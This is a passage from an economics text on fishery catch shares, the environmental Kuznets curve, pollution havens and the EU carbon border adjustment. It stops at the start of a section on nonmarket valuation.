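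Governments may have introduced catch shares where fisheries were already healthier or better run. Many of the 121 catch share fisheries were in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, which have capable regulators. But Costello and colleagues report that, before adoption, these fisheries were heading towards collapse much like the others. They also matched catch share fisheries with others in the same ecosystem or of the same species, and compared each fishery with its own past. In the simple comparison, catch shares lowered the probability of collapse by about 14 percentage points. Matching roughly halved that estimate, but it also showed a further benefit of about half a percentage point for each year of catch shares, enough to cancel the worldwide trend towards collapse. They estimate that if every fishery had switched in 1970, only 9% would have collapsed by 2003.

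These checks make it unlikely that catch shares merely went to the healthiest stocks, but they can't separate the effect of the shares from that of other changes made at the same time. A catch share is a fraction of a total that scientists have set, so a fishery that adopts catch shares often gets a firmer limit and closer monitoring too. Many of the fisheries in the comparison group had no effective limit. Some of the benefit may therefore come from limiting the catch, which a government could do without giving anyone a share.

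The ecologist Timothy Essington examined North American catch share fisheries in 2010 and found that catch shares mainly reduced year-to-year swings in measures such as the catch and the rate of fishing. The average levels of these measures generally didn't improve. Steadier catches are valuable to fishermen and processors. They also complicate the 2008 result, because a steadier catch will fall below 10% of its record less often, even if there are no more fish in the sea on average.

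The evidence that catch shares slow the race to fish is stronger. Anna Birkenbach and two colleagues matched 39 American fisheries that had catch shares with similar fisheries that didn't, and reported in 2017 that catch shares spread fishing over a longer season. Alaska's halibut season grew from a few days to about eight months after catch shares began there in 1995. These findings concern wasted effort and danger to crews, and they don't show that fish stocks grew.

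### Who gets the first shares

In theory, who first receives tradable shares doesn't affect how the fishing is done, but the first owners get something valuable. Governments have usually given shares away free to people who were already fishing, in proportion to their past catches. This wins their support, but it gives the most to those who had fished hardest, while crew members often get nothing and young people have to buy shares to enter the fishery. In 2007 the United Nations Human Rights Committee found that Iceland's system discriminated against fishermen who had not received free quota in the 1980s. New Zealand excluded many part-time fishermen, a large number of them Māori, from its quota allocation and later had to settle Māori claims with quota and money.

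Trading can also concentrate shares in a few large firms and leave small ports without boats. TerraDaily's *New Study Offers Solution To Global Fisheries Collapse* (2008) mentions ownership limits and community-owned quotas as measures that have sometimes helped. Canada faced similar choices when it divided its northern cod quota in 2026. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) reports that the inshore fleet receives 70% of the quota, down from 80% the year before. The larger boats' share doubles to 20%, and because the total has grown, their catch can triple. Allocation also affects conservation, because people who think the shares are unfair have less reason to respect them or report cheating.

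### Recovery among the stocks that scientists measure

In 2020, Ray Hilborn and colleagues compiled scientific assessments of fish stocks that supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. They reported that these stocks were, on average, increasing and were near or above the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. They credited management, because stocks tended to grow after governments reduced fishing. Where management was less developed, fishing pressure was about three times as high and fish were about half as abundant.

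The average covers only assessed stocks. Governments seldom fund surveys of fish that earn little, and countries that can afford good surveys can usually afford inspectors as well. The recovery of assessed stocks is therefore good evidence that management can work, but we can infer little from it about the unassessed half of the catch. Careful measurement doesn't guarantee good management, as the collapse of the northern cod showed.

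The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) of the United Nations tries to cover the rest, partly by using experts' judgement where data are poor. It classes a stock as overfished if the stock is below 80% of the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, according to Down To Earth's *UNOC3*. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports that 37.6% of stocks are overfished in the latest figures. The share was about 10% in 1974. Sustainable stocks make up a larger share when weighted by catch, supplying 72.6% of the landings that FAO assessed. Large and valuable stocks tend to be better managed than small ones.

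Small changes between reports in the share of stocks overfished are weak evidence of change in the oceans, because the methods and the stocks covered also change. FAO's 2024 report gave the share as 37.7%. According to World Fishing, a 2025 review that used a new method and covered 2,570 stocks gave 35.5%. MSC (2026), which certifies sustainable seafood, notes that the 2026 report covers more stocks than earlier ones, so its worse figure may not reflect a decline in the health of the oceans. The differences between regions are much too large for changes in method or coverage to explain. Atieno reports from the 2025 review that more than 85% of stocks are sustainable off Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada. Over half are overfished off northwest Africa, and about 65% are in the Mediterranean and Black Sea.

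FAO's definition is also based on how much people can catch. In a standard model of fish populations, the largest sustainable catch comes from a stock at half its natural size. A stock could then lose 60% of its natural size without counting as overfished, regardless of the effect on the seabirds and whales that feed on it.

### What catch shares don't reach

A cod share gives its owner a reason to protect the cod stock, but its value doesn't change if the net also kills turtles or albatrosses. FAO estimated in 2019 that boats throw back about 9 million tonnes of unwanted catch a year, roughly a tenth of what they take. Catch shares can increase these discards, because a fisherman whose quota covers only the fish he lands may throw back small ones to make room for bigger ones.

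Ownership also does little to protect slow-growing fish. If a stock grows by 3% a year and other investments earn 9%, an owner who cares only about profit does best by catching everything and investing the proceeds. Costello and colleagues consider this rare in practice, but deep-sea species grow slowly and breed late. New Zealand introduced catch shares in 1986 for orange roughy, a deep-sea fish that can live for more than a century, but still had to close one of its main grounds for the species in 2000.

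Nearly two-thirds of the ocean lies beyond any country's 200-mile zone. Regional organisations set quotas there for tuna and some other species, but they usually need their members to agree. Owners can also escape the rules by registering their boats in a country that hasn't joined. Down To Earth reports that over half the stocks of highly migratory sharks, which cross these waters, are being fished unsustainably. A United Nations treaty that came into force in January 2026 makes it possible to create protected areas on the high seas, but it leaves fishing quotas to the regional organisations.

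Governments also pay people to fish more. Rashid Sumaila and colleagues estimated that governments spent about $35 billion on fishing subsidies in 2018, including some $22 billion on things like fuel and boats that increase the fleet's capacity. In Gordon's fishery under open access, a subsidy covering half the boats' costs would raise effort from 100 units to 110 and cut the value of the catch from 2,000 to 1,100. The subsidy would cost the government 1,100.

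Members of the World Trade Organization began negotiating limits on these subsidies in 2001 and reached an agreement in 2022, which took effect in September 2025. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing on the unregulated high seas, and for fishing overfished stocks unless the government is taking measures to rebuild them. The members couldn't agree on a general limit to payments that enlarge fleets, so a government may still subsidise new boats for a stock that isn't yet overfished. The agreement will lapse after four years unless members adopt broader rules or decide to keep it.

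## Do richer countries protect unpriced goods?

The fish stocks in the best condition tend to belong to countries that can afford surveys and inspectors, and the dirtiest city air is mostly in poor and middle-income countries. Both facts fit the hopeful idea that growth does damage at first, but people who become rich enough will pay to repair it. The economist Wilfred Beckerman wrote in 1992 that becoming rich was the best, and probably the only, way for most countries to get a decent environment.

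Economists call the statistical version of this idea the environmental Kuznets curve. In 1955 Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. In the early 1990s other economists found that pollution seemed to follow the same pattern.

### The curve and its turning point

The usual equation is

ln P = β₁ ln Y + β₂ (ln Y)²

where P is pollution and Y is income per person. Researchers normally add a constant for each country and often one for each year. Because both sides are in logarithms, the slope, β₁ + 2β₂ ln Y, is roughly the percentage change in pollution when income rises by 1%. If β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative, the slope shrinks as income grows and reaches zero at the turning point, Y = exp(−β₁/2β₂). Beyond that income, further growth goes with less pollution.

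Suppose β₁ is 9 and β₂ is −0.5. The turning point is then exp(9), or about $8,100.

| Income per person | Pollution as a share of its peak | Change in pollution when income rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 38% | +1.4% |
| $4,000 | 78% | +0.7% |
| $8,100 | 100% | 0 |
| $16,000 | 79% | −0.7% |
| $32,000 | 39% | −1.4% |

A country that starts at $2,000 and grows by 3% a year reaches the peak after 47 years. It takes another 47 to return to its starting level of pollution. A small error in the estimate of β₂ can also move the peak a long way. If β₂ were −0.45, the turning point would be exp(10), about $22,000, and the country would take 81 years to reach it.

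### The early estimates

Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger began this research during the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, when critics feared that growth would increase pollution in Mexico. In *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1994), they used readings from a United Nations monitoring network to study city air and several kinds of river pollution, including sewage and heavy metals. They found no evidence that the environment deteriorates steadily as countries grow. Most indicators got worse and then better, usually turning before income reached $8,000 per person in 1985 dollars, or roughly $24,000 today. Sulphur dioxide peaked at about $4,000 and smoke at about $6,000, while total particles in the air fell as income rose.

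The World Bank's 1992 report on development drew on a broader study, Shafik and Bandyopadhyay's *Economic growth and environmental quality*, which tracked eight indicators across many countries. Only sulphur dioxide and particles in the air followed the curve, peaking at incomes between $3,000 and $4,000. Access to clean water and sanitation improved with income from the start, while river quality tended to worsen. Municipal waste and carbon dioxide per person kept rising with income, and deforestation had no clear relation to it.

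### Why the estimates are fragile

*Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson, 2002) used newer data from the network that had supplied Grossman and Krueger's air data. The network had added ten years of readings and corrected many of the old ones. About one in six of the original smoke readings were duplicates. The sulphur dioxide readings that Harbaugh and colleagues could match between the two versions had a correlation of only 0.75.

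They then ran Grossman and Krueger's equation on the same cities and years with the corrected data. Sulphur dioxide, which had originally peaked at an income of $4,000, now fell until about $7,000, rose until about $14,000 and fell again. When they added the new years and cities, the peak moved to about $20,000, higher than any income in the sample. When they left out the United States and Canada, which supplied almost a third of the readings, sulphur dioxide fell steadily as income rose. Smoke still rose and then fell with income, but the height and position of its peak varied widely with the choice of equation.

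Harbaugh and colleagues conclude that these data can't show whether growth helps or harms the environment. They don't rule out that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer. A few monitors in an unrepresentative set of cities may be too crude to detect that pattern, and many countries may not yet have been rich enough for their pollution to start falling.

David Stern, an economist who has reviewed this literature several times, is more sceptical. In 2001 he and Michael Common estimated that sulphur emissions peak at an income of about $9,000 per person when they used data only from rich countries, and at more than $100,000 when they used data from the whole world. Stern thinks growth itself usually raises emissions, while better technology and stricter policy lower them in countries at all levels of income. Rich countries tend to grow slowly, so these improvements can more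 than offset the effect of growth there.

Newer statistical methods haven't settled the matter. Rodriguez-Poo, Soberon and Sperlich (2025), in *Inference on panel data models with a generalized factor structure*, studied carbon dioxide from 2005 to 2021 in the 27 European Union countries, the United Kingdom and Norway. Events such as a financial crisis or a jump in oil prices affect all these countries at once, but not equally, and researchers can't observe every such influence. Rodriguez-Poo and colleagues found the curve when they allowed for these common factors in a flexible way. When they ignored the factors, the bend was too weak to distinguish from no bend. A standard method that assumes a simpler form for the factors gave a bend in the opposite direction.

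They prefer their own method, and a test of its main assumption found no problem, but they warn that no test can fully confirm such an assumption. A government asking whether growth would eventually cut its emissions would get a different answer from each method.

### Why pollution might fall

The most familiar explanation is that richer people demand a cleaner environment. *Are Environmental Kuznets Curves Misleading Us?*, by William Moomaw and Gregory Unruh, describes a version in which the environment is a luxury good, one that people spend a growing share of their income on as they get richer. Surveys give this version little support. Bengt Kriström and Pere Riera found in 1996 that the amount Europeans would pay for environmental improvements generally rose proportionally less than their income. Demand can still grow with income even if the environment isn't a luxury good, and that demand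 probably matters. But families can't buy clean air for themselves, so their demand has little effect until a government acts on it.

Technology could produce a hump without any change in what people want. Suppose emissions per dollar of output fall by 3% a year in every country. A poor economy growing by 6% a year will emit about 3% more each year. Once it is richer and its growth slows to 2%, its emissions will fall by about 1% a year. *The Green Solow Model*, by William Brock and Scott Taylor, develops this idea. In the United States, emissions of sulphur dioxide, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds began to fall per dollar of output about 25 years before total emissions of them peaked. The laws of the 1970s therefore can't have started the improvement in technology, though they may have accelerated it. Some of the early progress probably came from firms saving fuel.

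A shift from factories to services would also make an economy pollute less per dollar of output. But the shift lowers total pollution only if the country makes less steel and cement, rather than just adding services. If people buy as much steel as before but import it, the pollution from making it moves to another country.

Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker tested these explanations on American manufacturing, whose emissions of the main air pollutants fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008, although output grew. Most of the fall came from making the same products more cleanly. Shapiro and Walker attribute most of the fall to stricter regulation, and less of it to trade and general productivity growth. This is good evidence that the fall did not come mainly from a shift to cleaner industries or to imports, but the study covers only one country and leaves out carbon dioxide.

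Some evidence also suggests that political voice helps reduce pollution. Harbaugh and colleagues found that each extra point on a ten-point democracy scale was associated with about 3 micrograms less sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of air, compared with an average of 49. Mariano Torras and James Boyce reported in 1998 that literacy and political rights were strongly linked to cleaner air and water, especially in poorer countries. Richer countries also tend to be more democratic, so a simple chart of income against pollution can make income appear responsible for what voters and courts achieved. India's Supreme Court, for example, ordered catalytic converters when the country's income was still far below the early estimates of the turning point.

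### Which goods wealth protects

In 1995 Kenneth Arrow and ten colleagues pointed out that the hump had appeared mainly for pollutants that harm people nearby and soon. They saw no such pattern for harms that build up slowly or spread over long distances. Later research has complicated this division but mostly supports it.

| Good or harm | Usual pattern as income rises | Who is harmed, and when |
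|---|---|---|
| Unsafe water and poor sanitation | Falls from the start | The household, within days |
| Smoke and sulphur dioxide in cities | Often rises, then falls, at no fixed income | People nearby, within days or years |
| Municipal waste | Rises more slowly than income, and may peak when countries are rich | Mostly people near dumps |
| Carbon dioxide | Rises, then falls in some rich countries | Everyone, for centuries |
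| Loss of species | No reliable turning point | Future generations, permanently |

Household waste is visible, but *Economics of the Generation and Management of Municipal Solid Waste* found that waste per person rises with income, though less than proportionally. It estimated that the world produced 1.3 billion tonnes in 1990. *Global patterns and mechanisms of decoupling municipal solid waste generation from economic growth* found that waste eventually peaks as income rises, and gives two estimates of where, at about $33,000 and $37,000 of national income per person. Most countries are well below both figures.

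Wealth changes where waste goes much more than how much is produced. The World Bank estimated in 2018 that high-income countries collected 96% of their waste and low-income countries 39%. Residents of a rich city want the rubbish off their street, and they can pay to have it removed without producing any less. Rich countries therefore protect their streets much better than whatever lies beneath their landfills.

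Species are even harder to protect. In 2003, Simon Dietz and Neil Adger tested whether species loss in tropical countries first rises and then falls as income grows. Richer countries made more effort at conservation, but Dietz and Adger found no income at which species loss began to fall. The number of extinct species can never go down, so economic growth can at most slow the losses.

### Emissions that fall while income grows

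Economists call it relative decoupling when emissions grow more slowly than income, and absolute decoupling when emissions fall while income grows. Absolute decoupling of carbon dioxide used to be rare outside recessions and energy crises. Moomaw and Unruh found that in most countries where emissions per person had stopped rising, the change came around the oil price shocks of the 1970s, at very different levels of income. Fuel prices seem to have mattered more than how rich the countries were.

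It is now fairly common for a country's fossil fuel emissions to fall while its economy grows. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, counted 35 countries where this happened over the decade to 2024, about twice as many as in the decade before. These figures cover only emissions within each country's borders, so a country that closes a steelworks and imports the steel appears to have improved, even if the foreign steelworks emits more.

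Consumption-based accounts correct for this by adding the emissions from making a country's imports and subtracting those from making its exports. *Are EU low-carbon structural funds efficient in reducing emissions?* (Dueñas and Mandel, 2024) cites work by Monika Papież and colleagues comparing the two methods in the European Union. That work found progress in decoupling emissions within borders from economic growth, but no such progress for consumption-based emissions in either the older or the newer member states.

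Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel reached a more favourable result in 2023 on whether absolute decoupling had happened. Of 36 high-income countries, 11 had cut their consumption-based emissions between 2013 and 2019 while their economies grew. The two findings can both be right, because an average over a group of countries can hide a few successes, and the studies cover different years. But Vogel and Hickel add that at the rates they observed, the 11 countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%. They judge this far too slow by a demanding standard, which gives every person in the world an equal share of the remaining carbon budget, but it would also be too slow for most other climate targets.

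Having money to spend on the problem isn't enough either. Dueñas and Mandel examined regional spending that the European Union labels as low-carbon. More of this spending was associated with higher long-term emissions per person in the least developed regions, and with no significant long-term reduction in richer ones. Building new grids and other infrastructure uses energy at first, so some of the benefit may come later. Some of the money may also have gone to wasteful projects.

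### What a correlation can't promise

Comparisons between countries can refute sweeping claims about growth and pollution. Sulphur dioxide has fallen in enough growing economies to show that growth need not make the air dirtier. Carbon dioxide rose with income in so many countries, for so long, that growth can't be said to reduce every kind of pollution by itself.

It is much harder to predict one country's future from a comparison with others. Suppose countries with capable governments both grow faster and control pollution better. Richer countries would then tend to be cleaner, but a country that became rich from oil under a weak government might stay dirty. The income at which pollution starts to fall can also change over time. China's sulphur dioxide emissions peaked around 2006, at a much lower income than America's had in the 1970s, partly because China could require equipment that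 other countries had already developed.

Much of the fall in pollution on the downward half of the curve also came from laws like those that cleaned the air of London and the United States. Grossman and Krueger themselves warned that the improvement was not automatic, and thought policy was the main link between higher income and less pollution. A minister who cites the curve as a reason to postpone a clean air law is therefore postponing the kind of policy that helped produce the decline in other countries.

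Even if the curve were perfectly reliable, the improvement could come too late. Arrow and colleagues objected that relying on growth assumes the damage will be reversible and won't undermine growth. City air recovers within weeks of the chimneys closing, so the next generation can have clean air even if the correction is late. But a species that dies out when income is $5,000 doesn't return when income reaches $20,000, and the soil of Martinique will hold chlordecone however rich the island becomes.

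Pollutants that accumulate fall between these cases. In the example of the country growing from $2,000, annual emissions are back to their starting level in year 95, and half of the emissions over that period come after the peak. The country has recovered by then if rain washes the pollutant out of the air, but if the pollutant stays there for centuries, as a large share of carbon dioxide does, the amount in the air is still rising.

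## When jurisdictions compete: pollution havens and weaker rules

A rich country can clean its air by making steel with less smoke, or by closing its mills and buying steel from a country with weaker rules. Critics of free trade have long feared that rich countries made much of their improvement the second way. Some also fear that governments keep their rules weak to stop mills from leaving. These worries combine three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

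| Claim | How it would happen | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution haven effect: stricter rules shift some activity elsewhere | Cleaning costs money, and firms that were close to moving do so | Polluting industry shrinks where rules tighten, compared with similar industry elsewhere |
| Pollution haven hypothesis: trade moves dirty industry to poor countries on the whole | Weak rules outweigh all other differences in cost | Poor countries specialise in dirty goods and rich countries in clean ones |
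| Race to the bottom: governments weaken rules to attract industry | Each government undercuts its rivals | Governments relax their rules when rivals do |

Suppose a new rule raises the cost of a tonne of domestic steel from 600 to 612. A customer who could import steel for 605 switches, while one who could import it only for 650 stays with the domestic mill. A rule can therefore move some production even when it adds little to costs. Where most steel is made also depends on ore, capital, skilled workers and shipping. Governments may compete over rules even if mills rarely move, as long as ministers believe the mills will.

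### Strict and lenient counties

The American Clean Air Act created something close to an experiment. After 1970 it put stricter rules on polluters in counties whose air broke a national standard, and left most existing plants in other counties alone. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone 2002) compared the two groups using 1.75 million observations of factories from 1967 to 1987. The study could also follow a factory as its county's status changed, and compare it with cleaner factories in the same county. For example, when a recession hit Pittsburgh in the early 1980s, both kinds of factory cut back, so comparing them separates the law's effect from the recession's.

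Between 1972 and 1987, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the lenient ones, equal to 3.4% of American manufacturing jobs. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 118,000 to just over a million.

Greenstone could not tell whether the lost activity went abroad or to lenient counties. Moves within the country also exaggerate the estimated loss. If a factory with 100 jobs moves from a strict county to a lenient one, the gap in jobs between them widens by 200, although no job has disappeared. If every lost job had moved this way, the strict counties would have lost only half the estimated number, and the country would have lost none. That extreme is unlikely, since steelworks and paper mills are expensive to move and a lenient county could later become strict.

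Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, found a problem with Greenstone's results for the early years. Greenstone inferred each county's status from its air monitors, but before 1978 the government classified whole regions, so one dirty county could put all its neighbours in the strict category. Using the official designations, Cropper and colleagues found no significant effect on jobs before 1978, but a loss of about 500,000 between 1978 and 1988. This supports the size of Greenstone's estimate more than its timing. Congress also toughened the rules for new factories in 1977, so the later losses could reflect either those rules or the switch to classifying individual counties. But geography probably mattered, because in 1972 two-thirds of counties were officially in the strict category for particles, which left firms few places to move to avoid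 the rules.

### Imports from Canada and Mexico

Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied how United States trade with Canada and Mexico changed between 1977 and 1986 in about 130 industries. The industries whose pollution control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from both countries. The overall pattern of trade seems to contradict the idea of pollution havens, because in the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States tended to import dirty goods from Canada and clean goods from Mexico, where rules were presumably lax. Levinson and Taylor argue that this pattern mostly reflects Canada's natural resources and Mexico's cheap labour.

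Even this comparison can understate the effect. If a rule drives the dirtiest mills abroad, the mills that remain spend less on pollution control than those that left, so the industry's recorded costs fall just as its imports rise. Levinson and Taylor therefore predicted each industry's costs from incomes and other industries' pollution in the states where it operated. Both affect how strict a state's rules are, but they shouldn't directly affect the industry's trade.

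With this correction, a 1% rise in cleaning costs led to about 0.4% more net imports from Mexico and 0.6% more from Canada. For the average industry, the extra imports equaled roughly 10% of the growth in trade over the period. One standard test cast doubt on the assumptions behind the correction, but the effect remained positive when Levinson and Taylor changed the variables they used.

Environmental rules seem to move less industry than one might expect because the dirtiest industries are hard to move. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) found that pollution control is a small part of most industries' costs, and that the industries with the largest pollution control costs are also the least mobile. Once they accounted for this, they found that the rules had a significant effect on imports from developing countries and in dirty industries that could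 move easily.

### Used batteries

Battery recycling is a mobile industry. Recyclers melt down old car batteries to recover the lead, and both are easy to ship. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in the air from 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre to 0.15, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5.

*North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, by Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, examines the effects of the new limit in the United States and Mexico. Lead in the air fell by about 44% near the American plants that had exceeded the limit. Exports of used batteries to Mexico, steady for several years before 2009, had quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added by Mexican recyclers grew by 62% in the five years before 2008 and by 243% in the next five, while similar Mexican industries went from strong growth to almost none.

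To estimate the harm, Tanaka and colleagues compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with those whose mothers lived two to four miles away. After the American rule changed, the share of babies born weighing under 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points near the plants, from 9.5%. The share rose by 4.8 points, from 12.8%, in hospitals that serve mainly poor and uninsured families. They found no significant effect in private hospitals or other public ones.

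The increase began in 2009, with no sign of an earlier upward trend, which makes the American rule a likely cause. The evidence is weakest on air quality, because nobody systematically measured airborne lead outside Mexico City. The birth effects are larger than most studies of pollution find, though lead is unusually toxic and these mothers were poor. In the terms of the single-owner test, the American rule resolved a conflict between recyclers and their neighbours partly by moving recycling to Mexico, near people who had no vote in the United States.

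### Why American factories became cleaner

Tanaka and colleagues offer their case as a counterexample to the World Bank's 2020 statement that polluters had not fled to developing countries. But evidence from one industry with 15 American plants can't show that trade explains the general fall in pollution. To test that, we need to know what all of American manufacturing produced and how.

Total pollution equals total output multiplied by average pollution per unit, which depends on both the mix of products and how firms make them. Suppose a country makes 100 units of steel, each causing 2 units of pollution, and 100 units of furniture, each causing 0.2. Total pollution is 220. If the country shifts to 50 units of steel and 150 of furniture, pollution falls to 130. If it keeps the original mix but steelmakers halve their pollution per unit, pollution falls to 120. In the first case, however,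 another country may now be making the steel and suffering the pollution from it.

American factories cut their air pollution by 60% between 1990 and 2008, mostly by making the same products more cleanly. Shapiro and Walker (2018), in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?*, established this by dividing manufacturing into 1,440 products and calculating what emissions would have been if each product had stayed as dirty as in 1990. Levinson, in *A Direct Estimate of the Technique Effect*, puts the growth in real output at 35%, so pollution per unit of output must have fallen by about 70%.

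This calculation can't show why firms became cleaner, so Shapiro and Walker built a model in which firms cut pollution to avoid a tax on it, then calculated the tax that would explain the firms' actual behaviour. This implicit tax, which represents hundreds of overlapping rules, more than doubled for the main regulated pollutants but barely changed for carbon dioxide, which was unregulated. It also rose sharply in the states and industries covered by a trading programme for nitrogen oxides when the programme began, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?* An early version of the study, Shapiro and Walker (2015), attributed at least 75% of the fall in emissions to regulation.

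The share depends on the model, but the small role of the product mix comes almost directly from the data. Some movement abroad could still go undetected. For example, a battery factory that stops smelting its own lead and imports it instead would appear to make the same product more cleanly.

These results don't contradict the battery study, because rules can push some plants across a border while most firms stay and install filters. *China's Manufacturing Pollution* (Xie, 2024) used a similar model and found that regulation also played a major role in reducing factory pollution in China, one of the supposed havens.

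### When governments compete

Whether competition weakens rules depends partly on who suffers the pollution. Suppose a factory would bring a town 100 in extra wages and do 120 of damage. A town that bears all the damage should turn it away. But if 40 of the damage drifts into the next county, the town counts only 80 and lets the factory in. Local taxes can have the same effect, because a town that needs the factory's tax payments may accept harm that the wages alone wouldn't justify. The economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab showed in 1988 that towns competing for industry can still choose efficient rules when these complications are absent. When they are present, each government can end up like Gordon's fishermen, and some people expect the same of rival AI developers.

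American history gives some support to the idea of a race to the bottom. Greenstone notes that states were responsible for regulating air pollution before 1970, and few found it in their interest to regulate strictly. But voters may also have cared less about clean air then, and much of a state's smoke blew into other states.

Later evidence is less favourable to the idea that competition between jurisdictions weakens their rules. The political scientist David Konisky reported in 2007 that American states adjusted their environmental enforcement in response to competing states, but he didn't find strong evidence that they mainly followed one another in weakening it. Mexico, which had gained business from its weaker lead limit, tightened its rules for lead smelters in 2015 after reports and press coverage of the danger.

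Competition can also make rules stricter. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. California had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and too many buyers for carmakers to ignore. Once a company has designed a cleaner car for California, selling it elsewhere costs little extra, and the company may want other governments to require what it already makes. Congress let other states adopt California's limits in 1977, and in 1990 it tightened the national limits to about the same level.

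California needed federal approval for its vehicle rules. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions revoking approval of the newest ones, and California sued.

The California effect also works much better for products than for production methods. A clean car stays clean wherever its owner drives it, so a rule about cars can spread with the cars. But a bar of recycled lead looks the same whether or not the smelter had filters, so a country that wants its rules to reach foreign smelters has to inspect them or charge for what they emit.

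### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union now charges for some of those emissions. It requires its own heavy industry to hold permits for carbon dioxide. This creates a risk of leakage, which is a rise in emissions elsewhere caused by stricter rules in one place. If Europe cuts 100 tonnes and foreign mills emit 20 more as a result, leakage is 20%. In 2019, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that European permits had caused leakage in manufacturing. But during the years they studied, permits were often cheap, and heavy industry received most of them free. Neder explains in *A guide to the EU CBAM* (2026) that the EU created the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) to replace those free permits.

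CBAM covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, emitted in making the goods. They may subtract an allowance for the free permits that European producers still get, and any carbon price the foreign producer has already paid. Suppose making a tonne of imported steel caused 2 tonnes of emissions, the allowance is 1.4 tonnes, and the producer paid €8 in carbon tax at home. If certificates cost €80, the tax is worth a tenth of a certificate. The importer owes 2 − 1.4 − 0.1 = 0.5 certificates, or €40, compared with €152 if there were no free permits.

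The certificate price follows the auction price of European permits. It was about €75 in the first half of 2026 and €82.32 in the third quarter, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Q3 CBAM certificate price rises to EUR82.32 as aluminium costs increase* (2026), which puts the charge on a tonne of basic Chinese aluminium at about €157.

Importers owe the CBAM charge on goods that arrived from January 2026, but they haven't had to pay it yet. According to SteelOrbis' *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (2026), certificate sales begin on 1 February 2027, and importers must hand in the first certificates by 30 September. It is therefore too early to measure how much CBAM reduces leakage.

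Developing countries object that Europe is imposing its carbon price on them without their agreement. Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) names India and South Africa among the critics and describes a wider complaint that the charge is unfair to countries still trying to industrialise. The goods the charge covers are a small part of most of these economies, but the cost falls heavily on a few industries. ETV Bharat's *Why Some Indian Exporters Have To Pay Europe For Carbon Emissions* (2026) reports that India's exports exposed to the charge equal 0.2% of its national income, and that iron and steel make up 90% of them.

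The deduction for foreign carbon prices gives these governments a reason to introduce their own. If India taxes its steelmakers' emissions, it keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. The EU has listed carbon pricing systems whose payments can be deducted, including those of Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (2026). This looks like a California effect for methods of production, but the evidence isn't yet strong, because South Korea and China started their systems before CBAM existed.

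Foreign producers can also respond to a charge on imported goods without cutting emissions. A company with one clean smelter and one dirty one can send the clean metal to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. And if Europe burns less coal, coal becomes cheaper for everyone else, which the charge does not prevent.

The EU already eased some of its rules in 2025, when it exempted most small importers. This saved a lot of paperwork and still left about 99% of the emissions covered. The changes now under discussion could matter more. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed revisions to the permit system, and in September Peter Liese, who leads the European Parliament's work on them, published his own draft. Neder (2026), writing for the campaign group Sandbag, says in *EU ETS amendments* that both would give industry more free permits and make the system less ambitious. Liese argues that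 industry needs the support to pay for cleaner production. A steel mill with free permits still has a reason to cut emissions, since it can sell any permits it doesn't use, but permits tied to output weaken its reason to make less steel. If the changes pass, Europe will have relaxed its rules partly out of concern for its industry, even with a border charge in place.

### Rules that nobody passed

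Studies of counties, imports and batteries measure what happens after a rule takes effect, so they reveal little about rules that governments abandoned for fear of losing industry. Suppose ten states consider a limit on smoke. Four pass it, and their polluting industries shrink by 5%. The other six drop it after a mill threatens to leave, and their residents keep breathing the smoke. A comparison of factories would show a modest loss of industry in the first four states and nothing unusual in the other six.

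The 5% may also understate what the other six would have lost, since the states most willing to act may be those whose mills can't easily move. Greenstone's study largely avoids this problem because federal law decided which counties faced strict rules. But it can't show what rules the states would have adopted if they hadn't been competing with each other, or whether the mills that threatened to leave were bluffing.

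Records of failed proposals can help fill the gap, though they seldom isolate one cause. In 1992 the European Commission proposed a tax on carbon and energy, provided that Europe's main industrial competitors adopted a similar one. They didn't, and the tax never passed. Britain also objected on principle to taxes set at the European level, so fear of foreign competition was only part of the reason.

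## Putting a value on goods nobody trades

A government that wants to tax smoke, or to decide whether a limit on it is worth the cost, needs an estimate of the harm in money. For many unpriced goods, nobody knows the monetary value. An official comparing a dam's electricity with the valley it would flood has a market price only for the electricity, so the calculation may omit the valley even if everyone involved cares about it. Economists have developed methods of nonmarket valuation to estimate these missing values. Some infer a good's value from what people do, and others ask people how much they value it.

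### Clues in what people buy

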